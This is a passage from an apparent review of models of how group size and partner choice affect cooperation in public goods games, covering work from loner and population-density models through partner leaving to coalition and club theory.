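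Fixed neighbours change this more than different learning rules do. Some simulations in the 2002 paper place players on a grid, where each plays with and imitates those nearby. With σ = 1, cooperators survive whenever r is above 2, but they need an r of about 3.9 if players can't stay out. Defectors surround clusters of cooperators, loners surround the defectors, and the boundaries move across the grid in waves. Average payoffs are no longer tied to σ, and for low r they fall below it, so the players would be better off without the public good. When r is above about 4.2, participants do so well that loners die out, and cooperation no longer depends on them.

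### Empty places instead of loners

In the optional game, groups shrink because players decide that joining isn't worthwhile, but they could also shrink because there are fewer individuals. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006) modeled this in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* by replacing the loners with empty space. Each group has N places, and each place stays empty with probability z, so a sparse population forms small groups. Payoffs from the game add to a baseline birth rate, births also require empty space, and individuals die at a constant rate.

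The difference in payoff between defectors and cooperators is the same function of z as before. When defectors are common, few individuals are born and the population shrinks. Groups get smaller until cooperators do better than defectors. Cooperators then multiply, the population grows, and larger groups give defectors the advantage again. Hauert (2006), in *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, an online tutorial on the model, points out that this feedback can't work when a group has only two places. A game takes place only if both are full, so group size never moves from one side of r to the other.

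Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, worked out what happens for each value of r. The results below are for eight places, a baseline birth rate of 1 and a death rate of 1.2.

| r | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2.37 | Extinction |
| 2.37 to 6.53 | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Above 6.53 | Only cooperators remain |

In the lower part of the middle range, up to about 3.5, the population approaches its steady state through shrinking oscillations; above that, it does so without oscillating. Cooperators can replace defectors completely at r = 6.53, well below eight, because some places are always empty.

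So this population usually settles, unlike the one with loners. Births slow as space runs out, which dampens the swings, while the difficulty of finding partners in a sparse population amplifies them. Lasting cycles occur only in a very narrow range, where the two effects nearly balance. A correction to *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* gives an example, with somewhat different settings, in which a stable cycle exists at r = 2.76 and is replaced by a steady state at about r = 2.77.

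The population again settles at a density at which the groups that play have r members on average, but a higher r now brings more cooperation. With the settings in the table, individuals fill 31% of the places when r = 3, and 40% of them cooperate. When r = 6, they fill 75% of the places and 76% cooperate. In a crowded population, few births succeed because space is scarce, so individuals need high payoffs just to replace themselves, which only a largely cooperative population provides. Large groups are therefore a sign of successful cooperation here, although small groups allow cooperation to recover.

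The population doesn't recover if it starts with too few individuals or too many defectors; it then goes extinct at any r. Deaths outnumber baseline births in this example, so defectors can't survive without cooperators to exploit, and even cooperators die out if they are too sparse to find each other. If the death rate is 0.8, individuals can maintain their numbers without the game, so the population doesn't go extinct. Cooperators and defectors then coexist from any mixed starting point when r is between about 2.5 and 7.1.

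All of these models use the linear game. But Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, combine changing density with benefits that rise at an increasing rate when cooperation is low and at a decreasing rate when it is high. In their model, variation in neighbourhood size favours coexistence.

### Casual groups

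People also form groups with no project in mind, as when they stop to talk on a pavement. Sociologists described such casual groups in the 1960s. In their description, people who are alone join others at one rate, and people in groups leave at another rate to be alone. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, let the members of these groups play an n-person version of the Snowdrift game. Everyone in a group receives b if at least one member shovels the snow, and those who shovel split the cost c. A person who is alone receives b only by shovelling.

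The modellers compare three rules for how people join groups. Under the first, people who are alone pair up only with each other, so no group has more than two members. Under the second, all groups are equally attractive. Under the third, a group's attractiveness is proportional to its size. Each rule leads to a stable distribution of group sizes that depends only on the ratio of the joining rate to the leaving rate. When that ratio is 5, the formulas give the following values, counting a person alone as a group of one.

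| Whom people join | Average group size | Groups that consist of one person | Everyone cooperates if c/b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only others who are alone | 1.71 | 29% | 0.44 |
| Any group equally | 2.15 | 36% | 0.59 |
| Larger groups more | 2.79 | 47% | 0.73 |

The rule that produces the largest groups on average also keeps full cooperation stable at the highest costs. To see why, suppose that everyone cooperates and one person considers defecting. In a group of n she would save c/n, since the others would shovel anyway, but when alone she would lose b − c. Full cooperation is therefore stable if people are alone often enough. It would never be stable if all groups had the same size, two or more, because a single defector would always have someone to shovel for her.

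The last column has a problem, however. To calculate payoffs, Fontanari and Santos pick a player at random and then pick a group size for her, counting every group equally. Under the last rule, a player is then alone in 47% of her games. But larger groups contain more people, so only one in six people is alone, and that share is the same under all three rules.

Fontanari and Santos also analyze the case in which each group is weighted by its number of members. The threshold for c/b then equals the share of groups that consist of one person, so it falls to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.47. This weighting seems to better describe people who move between these groups. The three rules stay in the same order, but for a different reason. People are alone equally often under each rule, but larger groups split the cost more ways, which leaves less to gain by defecting.

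The choice between the two calculations matters more for the paper's most striking result. As people become less likely to leave, the average group grows without limit. When larger groups are more attractive, full cooperation remains stable in the first calculation as long as c is less than about 61% of b, but in the second this threshold falls to zero.

Average group size does not reliably predict cooperation in this game. If c is 40% of b and every group has three members, 52% of the population cooperate. With the last rule, casual groups average 2.79 members, and everyone cooperates under both calculations. This large effect depends on the game, and Fontanari and Santos note that it would disappear with linear payoffs.

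The distributions have some empirical support. The one that results when all groups are equally attractive fits counts of pedestrians, shoppers and children in playgrounds. More recent data on face-to-face contact include more large groups than it predicts, so they fit the last rule better. Such groups don't appear to have a best size. In the model, the distribution of group sizes becomes stable even though each person keeps moving between groups of different sizes. Cooperation doesn't affect this distribution, because a group of defectors attracts as many newcomers as a group of cooperators of the same size. The population therefore can't move towards sizes at which it would cooperate more. The calculations also assume that people change groups much faster than they change strategies.

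### Sizes and partners drawn at random

Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Effects of group size and noise on cooperation in population evolution*, draw each group's size at random from a range instead of modeling how players join and leave. A population of 100,000 players plays the linear game in these groups. With sizes from one to five and r = 3.5, the population ends up either fully cooperative or mixed, depending on the initial share of cooperators. As r rises and falls, the population can also remain in one of these states at values of r where it would not have entered it (hysteresis).

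Peña's result implies that cooperators should take over from any starting point, because the average group has three members and r is higher than that. The second outcome comes from an unusual rule for reproduction. After each game, one individual dies, and the type whose members earned more in total is more likely to supply the replacement. If four cooperators and one defector form a group, each cooperator earns 1.8 and the defector earns 2.8, but the cooperators earn 7.2 together. If there is little noise in the comparison, the replacement is almost certain to be a cooperator. The rule thus tends to favor whichever type is in the majority, so the two outcomes are weak evidence of how variation in group size affects cooperation.

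*Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (Miszczak, 2025) models players on a grid, each with a set of partners drawn either from her neighbours or from the whole population. Some players, whom Miszczak calls roaming agents, repeatedly redraw their partners at random. In one version, they also redraw the number of partners.

A few roaming agents can help cooperation, but many can harm it. When players drew partners from the whole population, cooperation was higher with a tenth of them roaming than with none, and lower with two fifths roaming. When partners came from the neighbourhood, roaming made little difference or made cooperation rise more slowly as r increased. Cooperators probably benefit from keeping the same partners, so too much reshuffling cancels the benefit of a little variety, but the simulations don't test this explanation.

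Miszczak's simulations also do not separate the effect of variation in group size from that of average size. When each player picks K = 6 partners, they interact with about twelve others, because they also play with those who picked them. When the number of partners is random, from one to six, they interact with only about seven. Miszczak reports more stable cooperation in the second case, but the smaller groups alone could explain it. Players also redraw their partners and group sizes however well they have just done, so they pass through many sizes but nothing makes them stay at one where they cooperate.

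## Models in which players choose, keep or leave partners

Unlike Miszczak's roaming agents, players in some models respond to how others behave by seeking out cooperators, staying with them or leaving defectors. Most of these models cover only pairs, but they make it easy to see when leaving a defector is worthwhile and why leaving is harder in larger groups.

### Choosing among candidates

In 1982, Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza considered individuals that meet several potential partners, observe their strategies and pick one. They called the result selective assortment. They used the term structural assortment for cases where cooperators meet each other without choosing, for instance because relatives live close together.

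Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, give a simple version of the idea. If a share x of the population cooperates and each player chooses among k candidates, a cooperator finds at least one other cooperator with probability 1 − (1 − x)<sup>k</sup>. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, a cooperator's average payoff is 2 − 3(1 − x)<sup>k</sup>. They assume that defectors also prefer their own type, so a defector ends up with a cooperator only if all k candidates cooperate, and its average payoff is 3x<sup>k</sup>.

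| Candidates | Cooperators increase if their share is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | (never) |
| 2 | 21% and 79% |
| 3 | 13% and 87% |
| 10 | 4% and 96% |

When the share of cooperators is below the range, they die out because a rare cooperator seldom finds another to choose. When it is above the range, defectors increase because they seldom meet another defector and have to pair with a cooperator instead. A population that starts above the lower limit therefore ends up at the upper one.

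The assumption that defectors prefer each other is odd, since they earn more with cooperators. If defectors, like cooperators, picked a cooperator whenever they could, they would always earn 1 more than cooperators, however many candidates there were. So cooperators must be able to turn defectors down, which leaves the defectors with one another. Players must also be able to observe a stranger's strategy, or a reliable sign of it, before they play.

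### Leaving a defector

A player who can't judge strangers can still leave a partner who defects. Rudolf Schuessler studied this kind of exit in 1989 for anonymous players, whose new partners know nothing about their past. When two cooperators meet, they stay together, and a cooperator who meets a defector can leave. This works against the advantage that anonymity seems to give defectors, who can cheat one partner and move on to the next.

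In *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, Křivan and Cressman (2020) work out when this is enough. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and under the rule most studies assume, players leave any partner who defects. A pair of cooperators stays together for τ rounds on average, and every other pair breaks up after one. Players from broken pairs form a pool of singles, who immediately pair up at random without losing any payoff.

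In the public goods game with r = 1.5, each member of a pair earns 0.5 if both contribute. If only one does, she loses 0.25 and the defector earns 0.75. If neither does, both earn 0. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 whatever her partner does, so defectors would take over if players couldn't leave. The example below adds the option to leave, with τ = 5.

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators among the singles | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
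|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The pool always contains a smaller share of cooperators than the population, because many cooperators are in lasting pairs while every defector returns to the pool after each round. When 75% of the population cooperate, defectors have a cooperating partner in half of their rounds and cooperators have one in five-sixths of theirs, and the two types earn the same. The population settles at 75% cooperators if it starts with more than 25%, and cooperators disappear if it starts with fewer.

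By Fletcher and Doebeli's condition for assortment, a cooperator in this game must have a cooperating partner at least 33 percentage points more often than a defector does. With τ = 5, the difference can reach 38 points. With τ = 4, it never exceeds 33. In general, leaving can sustain cooperation in pairs only if

τ > 1/(r − 1)<sup>2</sup>,

which means more than 4 rounds when r = 1.5 but more than 25 when r = 1.2.

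### The cost of a new partner

So far, finding a new partner has cost nothing. Suppose instead that players pay a fee of 0.1 each time they enter the pool. When half of the singles are cooperators, defectors pay it after every round, and cooperators pay it after only one round in three. The fee therefore helps cooperators, raising their stable share from 75% to 89% and lowering the share they need at the start from 25% to 17%. *How Group Cohesion Promotes the Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Game* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier studies of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which small costs of leaving also promoted cooperation.

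A larger fee can make a cooperator better off staying with a defector. A cooperating partner is worth 0.75 more per round than a defecting one, or 3.75 over five rounds. If q is the share of cooperators among the singles, leaving is better only if 3.75q exceeds the fee. With a fee of 0.5, more than about 13% of the singles must be cooperators. Below that share, cooperators do better by staying with defectors, but then all pairs last equally long and defection takes over.

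Křivan and Cressman's most surprising finding is that, of all the possible rules for leaving in pairs, the best for cooperation is one under which only mixed pairs break up and two defectors stay together. This keeps defectors out of the pool, so a cooperator who leaves is more likely to find another cooperator. With τ = 5, cooperation can then survive when r is as low as 1.2, compared with 1.45 when players leave every defector. With r = 1.5, the stable share of cooperators rises from 75% to 97%.

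With free search, a defector has no selfish reason to stay with another defector and earn nothing. Křivan and Cressman suggest that defectors might dislike cooperators, as their title says. Even without such dislike, a search fee could explain why defectors stay together. A defector gains only 0.75q by searching, because a cooperator would leave her after one round, while a cooperator gains 3.75q. If half of the singles are cooperators (q = 0.5), any fee between 0.38 and 1.88 gives cooperators a reason to leave defectors and defectors a reason to stay together.

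### When caution makes partners hard to replace

Changing partners can also leave a player worse off because of how people treat strangers. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players use any strategy within a partnership, including cooperating in some rounds and defecting in others. Either partner can end the partnership after any round, and new partners know nothing about each other.

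In one of their examples, two cooperators each earn 55 per round and two defectors each earn 0. A defector earns 60 against a cooperator, who loses 1. If everyone cooperated with new partners from the first round, a player could defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. She would earn 60 in every round, and nobody could punish her. A population in which everyone cooperates from the start therefore can't be stable.

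The players can solve this problem by all defecting in the first round of each partnership and cooperating afterwards. Anyone who cheats later gains 5 once but must go through another unproductive first round with someone new. Each player has a 95% chance of surviving each round, so partnerships last about ten rounds on average, and the players earn 49.6 per round. When cheating is more tempting or partnerships are shorter, the initial phase of defection has to be longer. Economists call this phase trust-building, although Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* that players build trust by staying together, not by defecting.

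A mixed population can do better still. In the same example, about nine players in ten can be eager, cooperating from the first round, while the rest are cautious and defect once before cooperating. A cautious player exploits an eager one at their first meeting, and the pair then breaks up. Two eager players stay together. Because a new partner may be cautious, an eager player has a reason to keep a good one. This risk partly replaces the round that everyone would otherwise have to sacrifice, and average payoffs rise to about 54.

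Such equilibria show that cooperation can be stable when players are free to leave, but so can permanent defection. Graser and colleagues therefore simulated evolution in populations of 100, with and without the option to leave, for many combinations of benefits and partnership lengths. Mutation could produce strategies of almost any complexity. Players cooperated 42% more when they could leave, averaged over all combinations. That average depends on which benefits are included, but the option to leave never reduced cooperation.

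Part of the reason is that a population can escape permanent defection more easily when players can leave their partners. Among defectors, a player who leaves after every round earns as much as one who stays, so leaving can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a mutant can defect once, stay, and cooperate if the partner has also stayed. Two such mutants recognise each other by staying, and they lose nothing to the other defectors, who have already left.

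Staying with a defector is sometimes better than leaving. While defectors are rare, a player who stays and defects in return keeps the defector from exploiting somebody else. Staying is also better if the next partner would almost certainly be a defector, but Graser and colleagues show that whenever the pool of partners is this bad, defectors are already taking over.

### Choosiness

Real partners cooperate to varying degrees. In 2008, John McNamara and colleagues modelled individuals that inherit both a level of cooperation and a level of choosiness, which is the least cooperation they accept from a partner without looking for another.

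Choosiness brings no benefit if all potential partners are equally generous. Suppose half of them give 0.6 per round, half give 0.4, and each search reduces a player's payoff by 0.5. Replacing a less generous partner with a random one brings an average gain of 0.1 per round, so a single search is worthwhile only if more than five rounds remain. Choosiness is therefore beneficial only if partners continue to vary in generosity, which mutation can ensure, and players live long enough to benefit from a better partner.

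Once many individuals are choosy, generosity becomes advantageous because stingy individuals keep losing their partners. As generosity increases, choosy individuals can set a higher standard for their partners. This lets cooperation evolve more gradually than it can in models with fixed cooperators and defectors. But if everyone became equally generous, choosiness would again be wasted effort, and stingy mutants would be less likely to lose their partners.

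### What changes in larger groups

A player who leaves a defector gives up nothing of value in a pair, but a cooperator who leaves a group of five with one defector gives up three cooperative partners. If her departure breaks up the group, all four cooperators lose one another because of one defector.

Fully cooperative groups are also harder to find as group size grows. If half of the singles are cooperators, a cooperator finds one cooperating partner in 1 of 2 attempts, four in 1 of 16, and nine in 1 of 512. With r = 3, a contributor in a group of five earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1.4 if there is one defector, but only 0.8 on average in a new random group. Refusing every group with a defector is then worthwhile only if a fully cooperative group, once found, lasts more than 17 rounds on average.

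Qu and colleagues simulated such groups, with r = 3 and 200 players. Each player always cooperates or always defects, and leaves if the number of defectors among the others exceeds her personal limit. When players live for 20 rounds on average, defectors dominate. A group of five then lasts only four or five rounds before someone dies, which is far too short to make up for a long search. When players live for 1,000 rounds, cooperators dominate, and the most successful of them tolerate no defectors. Cooperators who tolerate one defector become common earlier, because they can settle in a group while fully cooperative groups are still rare.

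In Křivan and Cressman's calculations, the r that cooperators need to survive rises quickly with group size. If groups last five rounds when everybody cooperates and otherwise break up after one, r must be above 1.45 in pairs and above 2.57 in groups of four. Even under the best possible leaving rule, the minimum r is 1.2 for pairs, 2 for groups of four and 4.72 for groups of ten. Much of this increase comes from sharing each contribution among more people. The minimum marginal per capita return falls from 0.6 in pairs to 0.47 in groups of ten.

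The best rule also becomes more tolerant in larger groups. With τ = 5, one of the two best rules for ten players keeps a mixed group together if it has at least four cooperators. Breaking up every mixed group is best only if uniform groups last at least 5 rounds for groups of four, 17 for groups of five and 50 for groups of six. So the success of intolerant players in Qu and colleagues' simulations depends on uniform groups lasting a long time, and is harder to achieve in larger groups.

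### Splitting a group

Qu and colleagues compare two rules for what happens when someone leaves a group. In one, the whole group breaks up. In the other, those who want to stay remain together and fill the empty places with singles. With an average life of 200 rounds, about 30% of players cooperate if groups break up, and more than half do if the remaining members stay together.

The successful cooperators leave any group that contains a defector, one by one, so mostly defectors remain. This helps the cooperators in much the same way as when pairs of defectors stay together, rather than by keeping cooperators together.

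Suppose the pool contains 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, all single. A cooperator's chance of finding four cooperating companions is 6%. If 16 of the defectors have instead stayed together in pairs, each of these eight pairs takes in three singles. A cooperator may end up in one of those groups, but there are now fewer defectors among the other singles. Her overall chance of finding four cooperating companions rises to 9%.

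Cooperators would gain far more if they could stay together. If four of them left their group's one defector behind, they would need only one new cooperator, so half of their attempts would succeed instead of one in 16. They would also have to agree on whom to leave, but players in Qu and colleagues' model can't do that, and members who stay can't refuse a newcomer.

In Kai Spiekermann's *Sort out your Neighborhood* (2009), each player plays a public goods game with her neighbours in a network and can cut her links to particular neighbours after each game. A cooperator can thus drop one defector and keep the rest of her group. Cooperators do well because they form clusters. Cutting particular links requires more information than leaving a group does, since a player must know which neighbour to drop and not just how well the group is doing.

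Groups have a fixed size in the models by Křivan and Cressman and by Qu and colleagues, where every empty place is filled immediately. Players can change who is in their group, but they can't make it smaller to keep defectors out. In Spiekermann's model, players can lose or gain neighbours as links disappear and form, so players' choices may change the size of a group.

### Walking away

Group size also depends on players' choices when they can leave their groups. Biologists once expected this mobility to harm cooperation. Gibbons and co-authors trace this view to work by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, in which free riders move from one cooperative cluster to the next without consequences.

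Athena Aktipis reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011). Individuals in her simulations play a public goods game with whoever is in their group. They stay if the group returns enough and otherwise leave, so they don't need to recognise defectors or remember past partners. In a later review, *Principles of cooperation across systems*, she describes this Walk Away rule as a social version of a foraging rule by which animals leave a patch once they have used up its food.

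Cooperators did best when individuals demanded high returns and so tolerated few defectors. High demands caused a lot of movement at first, but once cooperators had spread, individuals rarely had a reason to leave. According to the model's page in the CoMSES Computational Model Library, the population went from many small, short-lived groups to large, stable ones.

Groups in this model grow because individuals stay in them when most members cooperate, not because anyone prefers large groups as such. Successful cooperation leads to larger groups, as it does in the population model by Hauert and colleagues, where individuals are most crowded when cooperation is high.

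Large groups may also make it easier for a few defectors to go unnoticed. In the linear game with r = 3, each member receives three times the fraction of the group that cooperates. With one defector, that is 2.4 in a group of five and 2.7 in a group of ten. Someone who requires at least 2.5 would leave the smaller group but stay in the larger one. Leaving when returns are low therefore protects less well against defectors as groups grow, unless individuals also become more demanding.

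Janssen and Goldstone (2006), in *Dynamic-persistence of cooperation in public good games when group size is dynamic*, show that cooperation can last in a population even if no group is permanently safe from defectors. Agents play a public goods game within their group, can move between groups and have more offspring the better they do compared with the whole population. Groups of cooperators form and grow, but defectors eventually invade each group, and it dies out. Cooperation still remains high across the population if migration and mutation are rare.

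Powers's models don't test how late arrivals affect a group. Janssen and Goldstone's groups can't withstand late arrivals, but the population can maintain a high level of cooperation as long as cooperators establish new groups at least as fast as defectors destroy old ones. Frequent migration might help cooperators escape defectors, but it can also bring defectors to new groups too soon, which shortens the life of each cooperative group. Group size keeps changing, and no group settles at a size that protects it.

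### Leaving cooperative groups

In Prigent and Mullon's model in *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, individuals evolve to disperse more from cooperative groups, and this helps cooperation spread. If cooperators benefit from leaving defectors, one would instead expect individuals to stay where others cooperate.

Each group has a fixed number of places for adults. The adults play a public goods game, and those with higher payoffs have more young. The young either stay or move to a randomly chosen group, and some die on the way. All adults then die, and the young in each group compete for the vacant places. The probability of leaving can evolve separately for each number of cooperators among the adults.

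Because many of the young stay, group members are often related, which should favour helping. But the extra young that a cooperator helps her relatives raise compete for the same places as her own young and those of other relatives. When dispersal doesn't depend on cooperation, the harm from this competition cancels the benefit of helping relatives. Cooperation then spreads only if the cooperator's own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. In a group of four, with a total benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.3, her share is 0.25, so cooperation disappears.

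Competition between relatives eases if a larger share of the young leave when more adults cooperate. Suppose a group without cooperators produces eight young, of which four stay. If a cooperative group produces 16 and also keeps four, 75% of its young leave instead of 50%. The additional young compete mostly with strangers elsewhere, so competition between relatives no longer cancels the benefit of the help their parents received. Prigent and Mullon find this pattern when each further cooperator adds less than the last. The same number of young then stay, however many adults cooperate.

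With the linear benefits of the earlier example, cooperation can spread from zero to the whole population even though a cooperator's own share of the benefit is smaller than her cost. For this to happen, the young must already be more likely to leave a group with one cooperator than a group with none. This tendency can arise by chance while nobody cooperates, because it has no effect then. Prigent and Mullon think it more likely that animals first evolved to leave crowded groups, and that cooperation triggers the same response by producing more young.

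Moving must also be dangerous for cooperation to evolve. In a simulated population of 125 groups, defection persisted when only 5% of dispersers died. When 85% died, the population alternated between defection and cooperation and spent more time cooperating. Few young leave when moving is so risky, so relatives compete severely and gain more by easing that competition.

The prediction differs from Aktipis's mainly because leaving benefits different individuals. In her model, individuals leave to find better partners for themselves. In Prigent and Mullon's model, many dispersers never reach a new group, and the rest join a random one that is often less cooperative than the one they left. Leaving evolves there because it frees places for relatives who stay.

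The results also depend on how the models treat group size. In Aktipis's model a cooperative group can grow, so an individual that stays doesn't have to displace anyone. Prigent and Mullon keep each group at a fixed number of adults, so every young animal that gets a place keeps another one out. Young animals would probably have less reason to leave cooperative groups if those groups could make room for some of their additional young. The two models therefore apply to different circumstances: an adult among strangers with room to move should avoid defectors, while a young animal surrounded by competing relatives may help more copies of its genes survive by leaving a cooperative group. Prigent and Mullon note that there is still little direct evidence on whether animals respond to the amount of help in their group when deciding whether to leave.

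## Equilibrium models of groups formed by rational players

Most players in the evolutionary models inherit their behaviour or copy whoever is doing well. Economists more often assume that players understand the game, predict what others will do and choose what is best for themselves. Economists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. If players choose which group to belong to, the equilibrium also determines how large the groups are.

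### Clubs and towns

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, considered towns that offer different public services at different tax rates. The problem he addressed, as CSISS's summary *Charles M. Tiebout* explains, is that people have a reason to understate how much they value a public good, so that others pay for it. But a family that moves to the town with the best parks shows what it wants, and then pays that town's taxes. By "voting with their feet", people with similar tastes sort themselves into the same towns. Each town also has a best size, at which its services cost the least per resident.

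The economist James Buchanan developed a theory of membership size in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). For a purely private good, the preferred number of users is one person or family, and for a purely public good there is no upper limit. Many goods lie between the two. An introduction to his work by Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of a swimming pool, which many people can share until it gets too crowded.

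Suppose a pool costs 3,600 a year, which the members share equally, and each member loses 4 a year in comfort for every person in the club. In a club of 30, each member pays 120 in fees and loses 120 to crowding, a total of 240. A thirty-first member would save each of the others 3.87 in fees, but they would each lose another 4 to crowding, so they turn her away. Free-riding isn't a problem because only people who pay can swim.

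The club can stay at 30 only because it can refuse people. Suppose 50 people want to swim and anyone may join any pool. In two clubs of 25, each member pays 244, but a swimmer who switches clubs pays only about 242, because the larger club splits the cost among more people. As the other club shrinks, its remaining members pay more and have more reason to switch. Eventually all 50 share one crowded pool at a cost of 272 each. With a limit of 30, the other 20 could have their own pool for 260 each.

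### Coalitions that benefit outsiders too

Tiebout assumed that a town's services don't affect people elsewhere. A country that cuts its emissions, however, benefits every other country. Countries can form a coalition and commit to contributing, but they can't stop outsiders from benefiting, so there may be far fewer contributors than beneficiaries.

Suppose ten players each have 1 unit and play a public goods game with a marginal per capita return of 0.4. Without an agreement, nobody contributes and everyone keeps 1. Now suppose players can join a coalition whose members decide together whether all of them will contribute. If s members contribute and nobody else does, each member gets 0.4s. This is better than keeping 1 only if s is at least 3, so a coalition of two would choose not to contribute.

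| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member who leaves would earn | An outsider who joins would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | – | 4.6 | – |

Three is the only size at which a coalition contributes and nobody wants to join or leave. If one of the three members leaves, the other two stop contributing and her payoff falls from 1.2 to 1. If a member leaves a coalition of four, the other three keep contributing and her payoff rises from 1.6 to 2.2. Together, the ten players earn 19 when three contribute, compared with 10 without a coalition and 40 if everyone contributed.

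In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number above 1 divided by the marginal per capita return. With a return of 0.4, a hundred players would still have only three contributors. If the multiplication factor stays at 4 instead, the return falls to 0.04 for a hundred players, and the coalition needs 26 members. *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2023) scales the return this way so that the stable share of contributors doesn't depend on group size.

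Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties without outside enforcement achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derives the stable number of signatories for an n-person Prisoner's Dilemma with linear payoffs. In one example, cooperating costs a country 4 and benefits every country by 3. Only two of five countries sign, and each signatory gains 2. If all five cooperated, each would gain 11. In another example, the cost is 149 and the benefit to each country is 1. All 150 countries sign, but each gains only 1.

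A coalition can therefore include everyone only if losing one member would make contributing pointless for the rest. In that case, contributing isn't worth much even when everyone does it. Barrett finds that large treaties are stable when the total gains from cooperation are small.

### Agreements without a court

Barrett reaches a similar result without binding agreements, for countries that interact indefinitely and can punish each other only by defecting. If they are patient enough, a threat to defect forever after any defection makes full cooperation an equilibrium for any number of countries. But countries that can negotiate would rather start cooperating again than carry out the threat. Barrett therefore requires that the countries meant to punish a defector don't all prefer to forgive it.

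In the public goods game with a return of 0.4, suppose a defector makes amends by contributing alone for one round. The others each keep their 1 and get 0.4 from her contribution, so they earn 1.4. If they forgave her immediately and everyone contributed, each player in a group of n would earn 0.4n. Punishing is better for them only in groups of up to three, because four players would earn 1.6 each by forgiving. This limit of three is the same as with a binding agreement. The threat of punishment fails in larger groups because the punishers would give up too much cooperation among themselves.

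Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable way to deter free-riding. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol still benefit from the ozone layer, but the restrictions exclude them from some trade they value.

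### Refusing to let others free-ride

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) gives each potential member a veto. Players first say whether they are willing to join an organisation that punishes members who don't contribute everything. Those who are willing then learn how many they are and vote on whether to set it up, and a single vote against stops it. Finally, everyone decides how much to contribute.

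If the organisation costs nothing to run, the ten-player example has equilibria with any number of members from three to ten, and one with no organisation. All ten will join, for instance, if everyone expects a smaller organisation to be voted down. But members of an organisation of nine would earn 3.6 each, compared with 1 if they rejected it, so selfish players would have no reason to vote it down. Kosfeld and colleagues therefore also apply a stricter condition, that a player who deviates at any stage must be strictly worse off, and only the organisation of three meets it.

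Players who dislike earning less than others might vote against a small organisation. Suppose each player subtracts from her payoff the average amount by which the other nine are ahead of her, counting zero for those who aren't. In an organisation of four, she earns 1.6, but six of the other nine earn 1 more than she does. She therefore values the outcome at 1.6 − 6/9, or 0.93, and would rather have no organisation. An organisation of five is worth 1.44 to her, so the stable size rises from three to five.

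Getting everyone to join takes much stronger feelings. A member would have to give the earnings gap more than 23 times as much weight to reject an organisation of nine because of its one free-rider. In the four-player game that Kosfeld and colleagues tested with a return of 0.4, about half the weight is enough to reject an organisation of three. Most organisations in their experiment included everyone, but Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) report that groups of eight or twelve almost never formed one. A veto that helps prevent free-riding can also prevent cooperation that would benefit everyone.

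### Looking ahead

The stable size doesn't determine which players will contribute. If they decide one after another, those who go first have an advantage. Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2024), in *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, analyse four players with a return of 0.4 who can join a partnership that splits its members' contribution costs equally. The first player declines because she knows that the other three will then join. By the same reasoning, the first seven of ten players would decline and leave the last three to contribute.

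Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, also assume that players look ahead, but reach a more hopeful result. In their model, a player can propose a coalition, which forms only if everyone she names agrees. Once it has formed, its membership can't change, and the remaining players negotiate among themselves. A player considering staying out must therefore predict how the others will regroup.

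Their main example concerns regions that control pollution. A region that provides z units of control pays z<sup>2</sup>/2, and every region benefits from each unit. In a coalition of s regions, each provides s units, because it takes into account the benefit to all s. If there are four regions and all cooperate, each gets 8. A region that stays out can expect the other three to cooperate. They provide nine units in total and it provides one itself, which leaves it with 9.5, so one region stays out.

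With five regions, staying out is less attractive. If one region stayed out, one of the remaining four would too, and the first would get 10.5. If all five cooperate, each gets 12.5, so they do. Full cooperation occurs with one, two, three, five, eight, thirteen and twenty regions, but not with the numbers in between. Even when it fails, the largest coalition includes more than half of the regions. Ray and Vohra show that a hundred regions would form no more than seven coalitions.

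Applying the same procedure to the ten-player public goods game gives nine contributors instead of three. Suppose six players haven't yet joined a coalition. If one stays out, only three of the other five will contribute, and she will earn 2.2. If all six contribute, each earns 2.4, so they do. With nine players left, one who stays out can expect only six of the others to contribute, and she earns 3.4. If all nine contribute, each earns 3.6. With all ten players, one can stay out, rely on the other nine to contribute, and earn 4.6.

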